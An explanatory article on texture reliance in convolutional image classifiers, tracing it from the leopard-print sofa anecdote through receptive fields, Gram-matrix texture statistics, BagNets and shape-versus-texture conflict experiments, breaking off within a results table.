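# Why convolutional networks over-rely on texture: single-glance recognition versus scene understanding

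## The leopard-print sofa and the explanation it prompted

A convolutional network (CNN) is a neural network that slides small learned filters across an image and combines their responses layer by layer. Its most common use is image classification, which means choosing a label for a photograph from a fixed list. CNNs became the standard tool for this task during the 2010s, and by the middle of the decade their error rates on a large public test were close to those of a trained person. They also made mistakes that few people would make. In many of these, the label matched the object's surface, such as its fur, weave or print, but not its shape. Vision researchers call this a reliance on texture, and they still disagree about how strong it is and what causes it.

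In a much-discussed example, *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Artem Khurshudov (2015) wondered how a CNN could tell leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart when he could not. He suspected that it was matching coats and had no information about jaws or paws. To check, he gave an ordinary picture of a sofa in a leopard-type print to CaffeNet, a freely available network already trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the main classification contest of those years. The network returned class 290, which is the jaguar in the class list of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. The leopard is 288 and the cheetah 293.

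Khurshudov then tried commercial services, including Clarifai and Wolfram's ImageIdentify. He rotated the photograph 90 degrees for ImageIdentify, admitting that he had "cheated a bit". No service he tried, including Microsoft's and Google's, recognized the rotated sofa.

Readers who repeated the test got more mixed results. On 20 June 2015, a user called anglerfish submitted *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears* to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew more than a hundred comments. Two readers gave ImageIdentify the upright photograph, and it returned a small sofa and a settee. Another tried a different demo built on Caffe, the software Khurshudov's network also ran on, and got "studio couch, day bed" at 97%. That is about the best answer available, since the 1,000 contest classes include no plain "sofa". One of ImageIdentify's developers added that the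 team had never trained it to tolerate large rotations, and that showing it couches at all angles would easily fix the problem.

The rotated picture therefore tested both the influence of the print and the network's difficulty with unfamiliar orientations. CaffeNet's answer to the upright picture is easier to interpret, but it comes from one network and one image. It shows that a CNN can make this error, but controlled experiments are needed to determine how often CNNs make it and whether texture is the cause.

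### From pixels to a class label

To a computer a photograph is a grid of numbers. In a typical grayscale image, as Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, explains, each pixel holds one number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function that turns all these numbers into one score per class. The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on the subject, start from the simplest version:

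f(x, W) = Wx + b

For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, x is a list of 3,072 numbers. W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. With ten classes, the output is ten scores.

A CNN puts many layers in place of that single multiplication, and each filter in its early layers covers only a small neighbourhood. A filter is a little grid of weights, perhaps 3 by 3. At each position (i, j) in the image the network multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath it and adds up the products:

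r(i, j) = Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v), summed over all cells (u, v) of the filter

If the filter's weights are negative in the middle and positive around it, the response r is large wherever a dark dot sits on a lighter background. Sliding the filter across the picture is called convolution. It uses the same weights at every position, so the filter responds equally well to a black spot in any corner. Convolution doesn't guarantee the same for rotation, which is why turning the sofa could change the answer. The next layer applies its own filters to these responses, so it can respond to combinations, such as several spots in a ring. However many layers it has, the network is still what the course notes for Stanford CS231n, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, call "a single differentiable score function" from raw pixels to class scores.

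The last step, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), summed over all classes j

Suppose a network with only three classes gives the sofa a score of 5 for jaguar, 4 for leopard and 2 for studio couch. Softmax converts these to about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to 100%, so none is left over for "something else". Khurshudov complained that a classifier of this kind puts every image into the nearest category, however poor the likeness, whereas a person who sees none of the parts of a digit concludes that the mark is not a digit. A high probability for "jaguar" means that jaguar outscored the other classes, even if the picture does not closely resemble a jaguar.

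The weights come from training. The commonly used ImageNet set has 1,281,167 training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. A training program runs photographs through the network, compares the resulting probabilities with the correct labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program can calculate that direction because the network is differentiable. The only guidance is the label, and the label "leopard" doesn't show whether the coat, the whiskers or the branch underneath makes the animal a leopard. The network can therefore lower its error by using any property that separates the classes.

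### Texture, local shape and global shape

The sofa offers three kinds of information about what it is, and much of the later dispute turns on keeping them apart.

The sofa's texture is its leopard print. A texture is an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. For example, a patch of fabric from the seat has spots of about the same density, size and contrast as a patch from the backrest. A description of texture can therefore leave out where each spot lies, and computer vision has long exploited this. In *Deep Filter Banks for Texture Recognition, Description, and Segmentation*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2016) point to the wide influence of methods that pool measurements of small patches "in an orderless manner", in effect counting the patches of each type and discarding their positions.

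Local shape means the contours and parts visible within a small patch, such as the rounded end of an armrest, the corner of a cushion or a stubby leg. On a leopard, it would be an eye or an ear. Global shape is the arrangement of all these contours and parts, which for the sofa is a long seat between two arms, with a back behind it and legs below. Cutting the photograph into tiles and shuffling them would preserve the print and many of the armrest ends and cushion corners but destroy the overall arrangement.

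Texture and local shape are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A single rosette, the ring of dark marks on a leopard's coat, is a small shape with its own contour, but several hundred rosettes spread evenly over a surface form a texture. A network could misclassify the sofa because it counts spots and ignores contours, or because it detects contours well enough but only within small patches.

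### Khurshudov's reasoning

Khurshudov describes the jaguar as heavy with a large jaw, the leopard as having smaller paws, and the cheetah as slim, with black lines running down from its eyes. But their coats alone are enough to tell them apart. Jaguar rosettes are large and have a small black spot inside, leopard rosettes are noticeably smaller, and the cheetah has plain spots instead of rosettes. A network that must separate these classes gains much more from the coat pattern than from the jaw. One Hacker News reader pointed out that by these criteria the sofa had a jaguar print, in which case class 290 (jaguar) was the correct label for the pattern.

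A leopard's coat is also easier to use for recognition than its shape. Its outline in a photograph changes with pose and viewing angle, from a full silhouette with face and paws to only a back and a curled tail, but its spots are visible in nearly every view. Khurshudov guessed that a CNN handles the changing outlines by collecting matches for spotted patches from all over the image, without analysing the animal's structure at all.

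His other argument concerned rarity. If a dataset held 99 leopards and one sofa, always answering "leopard" would be wrong only 1% of the time, so training would do little to improve on that rule. That example doesn't describe ImageNet, which aims for classes of roughly equal size, with about 1,280 training photographs in each on average, and has a class for studio couches. But ImageNet can hardly contain many leopard-print couches, and the argument works if it is about those rather than sofas in general. Rosettes in the training photographs almost always go with a big cat, so a network that treats them as proof of one makes very few training errors as a result.

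Khurshudov accepted that adding enough leopard-print sofas to the training data would help, but he did not think more data would solve the problem, because people can print any pattern on any object and some anomaly will always be missing. He blamed local filters that discard structure, and thought a good recognition system would have to find the paws, the face and the tail.

### The Hacker News comment and its author

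One commenter in the Hacker News thread thought the sofa would surprise nobody who worked with CNNs, and blamed the press for the belief that these networks see better than people do. He had a personal connection to that belief, because a widely repeated figure for human error on ImageNet, about 5%, came from "one human labeler (me, incidentally)".

That remark points to Andrej Karpathy, who was then completing a doctorate on neural networks at Stanford. Karpathy writes on his website that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet" because he competed against an early CNN at sorting images into the 1,000 classes. The attribution is based on this match, which is close because the published comparison reports only two expert annotators, only one of whom had an error near 5%.

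Headlines about superhuman vision grew out of this comparison. Google's GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest with an error rate of 6.7%. The contest allowed five guesses per image and counted an image as correct if any of them matched the label. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) says he wanted a human error rate to compare with the network's. He did not expect people to score 100%, partly because of how the organisers had gathered the labels. They searched the internet for "Border Terrier", for example, and asked people only whether each result was one, which is far easier than choosing among 1,000 names.

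*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) reports error rates for two human annotators. The better one practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, with an error of 5.1% against GoogLeNet's 6.8% on the same images. If the two were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The other annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 wrong, and nearly half of those errors came from not thinking of the correct class at all. The well-known human error rate of 5% therefore comes from one well-practised person. In a later study by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, only the newest networks of 2020 matched the best of five trained labellers.

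The types of error are more informative than the totals. Fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, accounted for 37% of the human annotator's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. Small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, accounted for about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. GoogLeNet also failed on some sketches, statues, plush toys and shadows, which keep an object's form but lack its usual surface. The annotator made no mistakes of this kind, although the category covers only about six images.

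### Three claims in one comment

Karpathy's reply contains three claims about the sofa, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that CNNs are, in his words, "very good single glance texture recognizers". There was already a hint of this in the contest results. Russakovsky and colleagues grouped the classes by how much texture the objects have, and measured accuracy on each group with an "optimistic" model that combined the entrants' best results. Accuracy was 90.5% for untextured objects and 94.6% for objects with a little texture. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the objects' size in the image, and it appeared for both natural and man-made objects. This shows only that texture helps. A network that used shape and texture together would also do better when it had both, so the figures don't show which it would follow if the two conflicted, as they do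 on the sofa.

Karpathy likened the network's operation to a person seeing an image flashed for a split second, with no chance to look around and reach a "higher-level scene understanding", meaning a grasp of which objects are present, where they are and how they relate. He suggested that a person might also think they had seen a leopard under those conditions. One reader disagreed, arguing that people are very good at spotting things with faces and legs, and that those who could not recognise a leopard in a split second "were already eaten thousands of years ago". Neither side offered data. The 5% figure cannot settle the matter either, because the annotators took about a minute per image, and sometimes several minutes for a difficult breed, with 13 example photographs of every class beside them. If Karpathy's comparison is right, people who mistake the sofa for a leopard at a glance should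 recognise the sofa when they look for longer.

The remaining claim is that when leopard texture is "highly indicative of leopard" in the training data, a network will learn to associate the two. Karpathy suggested what he called a quick hack, which was to add many leopard-textured objects of different classes to the training set so that the network would use other features and depend less on the print. Researchers later tried a general form of this by swapping the textures of training images. Khurshudov agreed with Karpathy that the data encourage the habit, but held that filters that cover only small neighbourhoods would keep producing such errors however large the training set grew.

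The comparison with a human glance and the training-data explanation both assume that CNNs rely on texture. That assumption could be true even if either of them is false. People may recognise the sofa's outline even in a tenth of a second, in which case the network's error has no human counterpart. Or the network's design may favour texture whatever the photographs contain, in which case a training set full of leopard-print furniture would change little. Researchers have since tested the three claims separately, with different methods and often in different fields.

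## How a convolutional network adds up local evidence

Karpathy's phrase "texture recognizers" would describe a CNN well if the network scored a picture piece by piece and added up the scores. In a picture of a leopard-print sofa, the print would supply most of the total because it covers most of the sofa, and the sofa's overall outline would supply nothing. Whether a CNN works like this depends on how much of the image each unit covers and how the last layers combine the units' responses.

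### How much of the image reaches one unit

A unit is one filter at one position. In a first layer of 3 by 3 filters, each unit's response depends on nine pixels. A second-layer unit combines a 3 by 3 block of neighbouring first-layer units, whose patches overlap, so it depends on a square of 5 by 5 pixels. A third-layer unit, built the same way, depends on 7 by 7 pixels. Pixels outside a unit's square, called its receptive field, have no effect on its response.

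Most networks widen their receptive fields faster than this by thinning out the positions. A filter can move across the image two pixels at a time, or a pooling layer can replace each block of responses, usually 2 by 2, with its maximum or average. Neighbouring units then stand for points two pixels apart, and every later filter adds twice as much width. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule:

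r = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) · s(1) · s(2) · … · s(l − 1), summed over all layers l

Here k(l) is the width of the filter or pooling block in layer l, and s(l) is its stride, the number of positions it moves at a time. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters with a stride of 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2, the result is 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels.

Pooling widens the area of the image that each later unit covers, but it discards some information about position. The maximum of a 2 by 2 block shows that a dark spot occurred somewhere in the block, but not in which corner. VGG-16, a 2014 network with 16 layers of weights, pools five times, so neighbouring positions in its final feature map are 32 pixels apart in the image.

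By this rule, the final units cover regions 195 pixels wide in AlexNet (the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest), 212 in VGG-16, and 483 in ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network from 2015). The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so in ResNet-50 even a unit at the edge of the image can depend on every pixel.

A unit depends more on pixels near the centre of its receptive field than on those near the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a central pixel can reach a unit by many routes through the layers, while a pixel at the edge has very few. With three layers of 3 by 3 filters, there are 49 routes from the central pixel and one from each corner. They proved for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers,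 while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. In a ResNet for labelling street scenes, the receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the pixels with a noticeable effect filled an area only about 100 pixels across before training and 150 after it.

Networks with larger receptive fields tend to classify images more accurately, but the returns diminish. Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of receptive field size, though the networks they compared also differed in depth and many other ways. *Wavelet Convolutions for Large Receptive Fields* (2024) provides a cleaner comparison. It describes a layer that extends the receptive field to the whole image at every stage of a modern CNN. Using this layer in the small version of that CNN raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 percentage points.

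### From responses to a class score

The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each holding one filter's responses at all positions. AlexNet and VGG-16 pass these maps to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position, so they can treat a spot at the top left differently from one at the bottom right. *Network In Network* (2013) instead proposed global average pooling, which reduces each map to its average. The averaging has no weights to train, so it cannot overfit. GoogLeNet and the ResNets adopted global average pooling, followed by a single linear layer.

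This ending makes the class score easy to take apart. Let f(k, p) be the response of filter k at position p, N the number of positions, and w(c, k) the weight that connects filter k to class c. The score of class c is the weighted sum of the averages:

s(c) = Σ w(c, k) · [(1/N) Σ f(k, p)], with the outer sum over filters k and the inner sum over positions p

The order of two finite sums makes no difference, so this equals

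s(c) = (1/N) Σ e(c, p), summed over positions p, where e(c, p) = Σ w(c, k) · f(k, p), summed over filters k

The quantity e(c, p) is the evidence for class c at position p. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used this identity to map the regions that led to a decision. It also replaced the fully connected layers of older networks with average pooling, which raised the top-1 error rate of a VGG network only from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9%.

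The identity holds for any network with this ending, but what it implies depends on the receptive field. If f(k, p) depends only on a small patch around p, then e(c, p) is a score for that patch alone, and the class score is the average of the patch scores. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the arrangement of the patches cannot affect the class score. If each unit's receptive field covers the whole picture, e(c, p) can itself depend on the arrangement, and so can the class score.

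### The sofa in a hundred patches

Suppose that a network of the small-patch kind has two classes, leopard and sofa, and that the photograph consists of 100 separate patches with these invented scores:

| Patches | Number | Leopard score of each | Sofa score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard print | 70 | +3 | 0 |
| Sofa parts, such as armrest ends and legs | 10 | 0 | +4 |
| Neutral, such as bare wall | 20 | 0 | 0 |
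| Average over all 100 | | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Softmax turns the two averages into probabilities:

p(leopard) = exp(2.1) / (exp(2.1) + exp(0.4)) = 8.17 / (8.17 + 1.49) ≈ 85%

A sofa part is stronger evidence than a patch of print, but there are seven times as many patches of print. The ten sofa parts would need a score of 21 each to match the print's total. With the original scores, the sofa would win narrowly if only 13 patches had the print and the rest were plain.

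If someone shuffles the 100 patches, the averages are still 2.1 and 0.4, and the answer is still leopard at 85%. Assembling the parts correctly doesn't raise the score either. Brendel and Bethge (2019) observe in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that a linear model of this kind would find more evidence for a bicycle in five loose wheels than in an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

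In a real network the patches overlap, so cutting a photograph into tiles and shuffling them creates new patches across the seams, with edges the original did not have. The result is exact for shuffled patch scores but only approximate for shuffled tiles.

### Texture as a table of co-occurrences

In the 1960s the vision scientist Béla Julesz conjectured that a texture is fully described by how often particular combinations of pixel values occur in it. Later researchers replaced pixel values with the responses of hand-designed filters.

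Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, took their statistics from VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. For each layer they computed a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of filters i and j:

G(i, j) = Σ F(i, p) · F(j, p), summed over positions p

F(i, p) is the response of filter i at position p. The entry G(i, j) is the sum of F(i, p)F(j, p) over all positions, so it is large if filters i and j respond strongly at the same places. Suppose filter 1 responds to rings, filter 2 responds to small dots, and a print has four positions. If the dots lie inside the rings, as on a jaguar, the responses might be (1, 0, 1, 0) for both filters, which gives G(1, 2) = 2. If the dots lie between the rings, the dot responses become (0, 1, 0, 1) and G(1, 2) = 0, although both prints have two rings and two dots. Moving a ring and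 its dot together to another position does not change G(1, 2), because the sum is the same wherever the pair appears.

To check how much of a texture these tables capture, Gatys and his co-authors started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a photograph. When they matched the matrices from enough layers, the new image was almost indistinguishable from the original texture, although very regular patterns such as brick walls sometimes failed. When they used a photograph of an object, the new image kept small pieces of it intact but scattered them. Including higher layers, which have wider receptive fields, preserved larger pieces.

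They then trained a linear classifier to name the object in ImageNet photographs from the Gram matrix alone. Using the matrix from the last pooling layer, the classifier included the correct class among its five best guesses for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Discarding the positions of that layer's responses therefore lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

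By the rule above, a unit in VGG-19's last pooling layer covers 268 pixels, more than the 224-pixel image. Its response could already depend on how the parts of an object fit together, and the Gram matrix would preserve that response, so we can't conclude that the network needs only texture. Some information about position can remain too. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box from the bottom left corner of one source image reappeared near that corner in the synthetic version. They suspected that the cause was the zeros that the network adds around the image so that filters fit at the border. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that this padding leads CNNs to encode absolute position. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), a network with such padding could identify an image's location on a larger canvas with 100% accuracy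 even after global average pooling. Averaging removes the position index, but some filters respond differently near the border, so the averages still depend on the image's location.

Gram matrices also only partly match human ideas of texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 12 CNNs to compute the matrices for 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped or woven. They then grouped the images by the similarity of their matrices and measured how much information the groups gave about the human classes. The best result was about 2.7 bits out of a possible 5.5.

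Brendel and Bethge ran the opposite test, giving an ordinary network, VGG-16, images that had lost their global shape. They texturised ImageNet photographs by Gram matching, and the network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the images much harder to recognise. However, the test favours VGG-16 because Gram matching preserves the responses that networks of this type compute. The procedure does not produce usable images with ResNets, so the result may not hold for them.

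### BagNets

The same two researchers also built networks in which the small-patch condition holds exactly. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which combine responses at a single position and so don't widen the receptive field. BagNet-33, the largest version, keeps 3 by 3 filters at five points. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which applies the network to a muscle disease, places one near the input and one at the start of each of the four main stages. The receptive field is therefore 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 33 pixels wide. Without the last of these filters it is 17, and without the last two it is 9.

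A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear layer turns them into a score for every class. The network averages these scores over all patches and applies softmax, as in the sofa example. Brendel and Bethge trained it on ImageNet in the usual way.

| Network | Width of receptive field | Patch as share of a 224-pixel image | Correct class in top five | Correlation with VGG-16's class scores |
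|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% | 0.70 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | whole image | 92.9% | not reported |

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the accuracy figures for BagNet-9 and ResNet-50. BagNet-17 matches the accuracy of AlexNet, whose success in 2012 persuaded many researchers to switch to CNNs. Earlier classifiers that counted local features reached 75% at most.

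Because BagNets add up patch scores, we can look up which patches produced an answer. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognised flamingos by their beaks. Lettering counted as evidence for a book jacket, which led to errors on T-shirts with text. Fingers, beaks and letters are local shapes, not textures, and Brendel and Bethge report that eyes and legs mattered for recognising animals. BagNets therefore show that a classifier can work without the arrangement of parts, though it may still need their shapes.

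The exact size of the patch scores mattered little to BagNet-33's accuracy. Setting every score above a threshold to one and every other score to zero reduced the model to little more than counting patches, yet at some thresholds accuracy dropped by only three to four points.

Hiding parts of an image can test how closely an ordinary network adds up local evidence the way a BagNet does. In a BagNet, hiding several well-separated patches at once lowers a class score by exactly the sum of the drops from hiding each one alone. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks departed further from it, so the effect of one part depended more on the others.

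They also used BagNets to choose which parts of the image to hide. Masking the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 rated most important, about 13% of the image, lowered the average probability of VGG-16's leading class to 0.15. A popular method with full access to VGG-16's internal workings did slightly worse, lowering it to 0.16. BagNet-17 and VGG-16 evidently rely on much the same regions. In ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, the same masking left the probability at 0.37. So VGG-16 resembles a sum of local evidence quite closely, and the ResNets less so.

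### Whether ordinary networks use arrangement

BagNets prove that local evidence is enough to classify most ImageNet images, but not that an ordinary network uses only local evidence. ResNet-50's final units take input from the whole picture, so they could respond to whether a chair's legs are below its seat, and some of the network's five-point lead over BagNet-33 may come from such relations. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, found that CNNs do encode overall object shape, mostly in the last few layers. A network may also use both local evidence and overall shape, and favour one when they conflict. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks usually favoured texture in such conflicts, though *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this.

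Shuffling an image's tiles is the simplest test of whether arrangement matters, and the result depends heavily on tile size. In *RANDOM MASK* (2020), ResNet-18 classified 99.58% of images correctly when the tiles of a 2 by 2 grid were shuffled, 82.66% with a 4 by 4 grid and 17.56% with an 8 by 8 grid. The first figure is far above that network's normal accuracy, so the test images must have been ones it already classified correctly. *Semantic-Syntactic Discrepancy in Images (SSDI)* (2024) reports that ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.85% to about 19% when all 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels were shuffled.

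Small tiles cut eyes and paws in half and fill the picture with unfamiliar seams, so these collapses are weaker evidence than they seem that the networks use arrangement. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) makes this objection. It scrambles the features of a small-patch network instead of the pixels, which leaves the parts intact, and its results indicate that CNNs can learn spatial relations between features when they have the opportunity.

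Another way around the problem is to train networks on scrambled images, so that the scrambling is familiar when they are tested. Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, applied one fixed rearrangement to every image in both training and testing. The scrambling removed the CNN's advantage over networks without convolutions on object recognition, but affected texture recognition much less. They attribute this to a texture needing only one level of local features before the final sum, while an object needs parts that combine into larger parts. CNNs clearly benefit from this nested structure, but heavy scrambling breaks up small patches as well as whole objects, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of global shape.

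Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, shuffled the responses inside the network rather than the pictures. A normal VGG-16 scored 74.10% on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. When they shuffled the positions of responses in the last 30% of its convolutional layers at test time, its accuracy fell to 23.49%. When they shuffled these layers during both training and testing, the network reached 74.07%. The normal network had come to depend on the positions of responses in these layers, though it could have learned to do equally well without them.

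Both figures may be misleading. Fan and colleagues shuffled each feature map separately, which also pulled apart responses that belonged to the same spot, so the fall to 23.49% may overstate the role of arrangement. But the receptive field rule gives 76 pixels for the units that feed those last layers, more than twice the width of the picture, so the earlier layers could have captured the arrangement before the shuffling began. A harsher version of the experiment avoids this problem by shuffling the last 77% of the layers in both training and testing, so that the units before the first shuffle cover only 10 pixels. That network still classified 57.05% of the images correctly, 17 percentage points below the normal network.

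## Measuring texture against shape with conflicting images

Shuffling the tiles of a photograph tests whether a network needs their arrangement. The leopard-print sofa poses a different problem, because its arrangement is intact but its surface looks like that of another class. In late 2018, two research groups published tests built around images of this kind, giving the first solid measurements of the reliance on texture that people had suspected since Khurshudov's post. Both groups tested networks designed between 2012 and 2015, with the training usual at the time, so their results describe CNNs of that period. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, a later training recipe made the same ResNet-50 design depend much less on local detail.

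### Objects with another object's surface

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks trained on ImageNet use shape at all. Ordinary photographs cannot settle this question because their shapes and textures nearly always indicate the same object. Misclassifying an unusual image does not prove that a network ignores shape, since it may detect the shape but a stronger cue may override it. The researchers therefore ran a series of tests that varied how much other cues competed with shape.

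They began with silhouettes of 40 objects, half of them animals and half man-made, and filled each with the surface of something else. A teapot got the dimples of a golf ball, and a camel got zebra stripes. VGG-19 could choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its first choice matched the shape for five images, the surface for four, and neither for the other 31. For example, it labelled an aeroplane covered in otter fur a "hatchet". On average, the class that matched the shape ranked 209th.

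Because so few answers were clear, Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the two classes directly. The texture class was more probable for 23 images and the shape class for 17, only a slight lean towards texture. The type of object mattered far more, with shape more probable for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. One explanation they offer is that sofas come in many patterns while a leopard's fur varies little, so training may teach a network to discount the surface of man-made objects. The same group later wrote in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* that the networks had classified such images by texture, which is a stronger claim than the original numbers support.

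The next tests used images of objects without their natural surfaces. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet ranked the right class first for any of 20 glass figurines. VGG-19 had the right class in its top five for a shark and a grand piano, but failed on five other glass pianos. Many of the wrong answers fitted the material, such as "water jug" for a peacock. On 40 outline drawings, VGG-19 had the right class in its top five for two, and AlexNet for one. VGG-19 often answered "envelope", probably because training photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white.

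Solid black silhouettes were much easier. VGG-19 had the right class in its top five for 20 of 40, and AlexNet for 15. In the first test, which used the same 40 silhouettes, VGG-19 got only eight. So it could use many of the contours alone, but they lost much of their influence when another object's surface filled them. Colour also mattered, as VGG-19 recognised only nine of the silhouettes in red and gave "fire engine" for a red cannon.

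### Scrambled parts and sawtooth edges

The black silhouettes have almost no texture, so VGG-19 must have used their contours. Its errors suggested that it used short pieces of them. In one silhouette, the artist had simplified a bear's outline to mostly straight lines. People still saw a bear, but VGG-19 gave the labels "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which are objects that also have straight edges but otherwise have little in common with the silhouette.

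To test this idea, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes whose correct label was among VGG-19's top five predictions and made two versions of each. In one, they rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local contours but destroyed the overall form. In the other, they cut a sawtooth pattern into the edge, which changed the local contours throughout but preserved the overall form. Ten people named the objects in each version.

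| Version of the six silhouettes | VGG-19, correct class in top five | People, after one second | People, with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

VGG-19 misclassified only one rearranged object, a shirt, which it labeled "sweatshirt". It often classified the sawtooth versions as curly-haired dogs such as poodles.

Baker and colleagues concluded that these networks have access to local shape but not to global shape. The claim about local shape is well supported, but six images are too few to establish the claim about global shape. VGG-19 gave the correct class about 2.3 times as much probability when the parts were in place as when they were rearranged, so their arrangement had some effect. The sawtooth edge also adds misleading local evidence, because the network seems to respond to it as it would to curly fur.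 A network that detected global shape but gave it little weight would also fail this test.

Later evidence favours that interpretation, at least for other networks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained linear classifiers to identify an object's shape category from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. The classifiers were right for 66% of images whose texture conflicted with their shape, compared with about 6% for guessing. The network itself mostly classified such images by texture.

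### Making 1,280 conflict images

According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, Geirhos and colleagues began to suspect that networks relied on texture after training them on images with one kind of noise. The networks beat people on that noise but failed on another kind that looked almost the same. A little noise quickly spoils the fine structure of an image, but the object's shape remains recognizable under much more.

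They used 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). For each category they collected ten photographs of objects on a white background and three texture pictures. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur. For man-made objects, they used pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, because a texture that a network could not recognise by itself would be useless for testing texture against shape.

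To combine an object with a texture they used style transfer, a technique that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge had developed from their texture synthesis. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image x to make this sum as small as possible:

L(x) = a · Σ [F(x) − F(object)]² + b · Σ [G(x) − G(texture)]²

F stands for the responses of a trained CNN at every position. The first term grows when a response differs from the one at the same position in the object photograph, so it keeps the contours in place. G stands for the Gram matrices, so the second term brings in the texture without fixing where it goes. The weights a and b set the balance between the two terms.

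The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. This gave 1,280 images, which one person can get through in 47 minutes. In 80 of them, the shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture. The researchers excluded these from the scoring, so the results are based on the 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflict.

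### How people and networks answered

The study had 97 observers across nine experiments, and each person took part in only one. The main human result comes from ten of these observers. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise meant to limit further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers asked them to choose the category they saw, told them there was "no right or wrong answer", and did not mention shape or texture. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as a cat.

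Before using the conflicting images, they tested shape and texture separately. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of correct answers. The last row gives shape answers as a percentage of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture pictures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
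| Black silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Edge drawings | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Conflict images | 42.9 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 22.1 | 95.9 |

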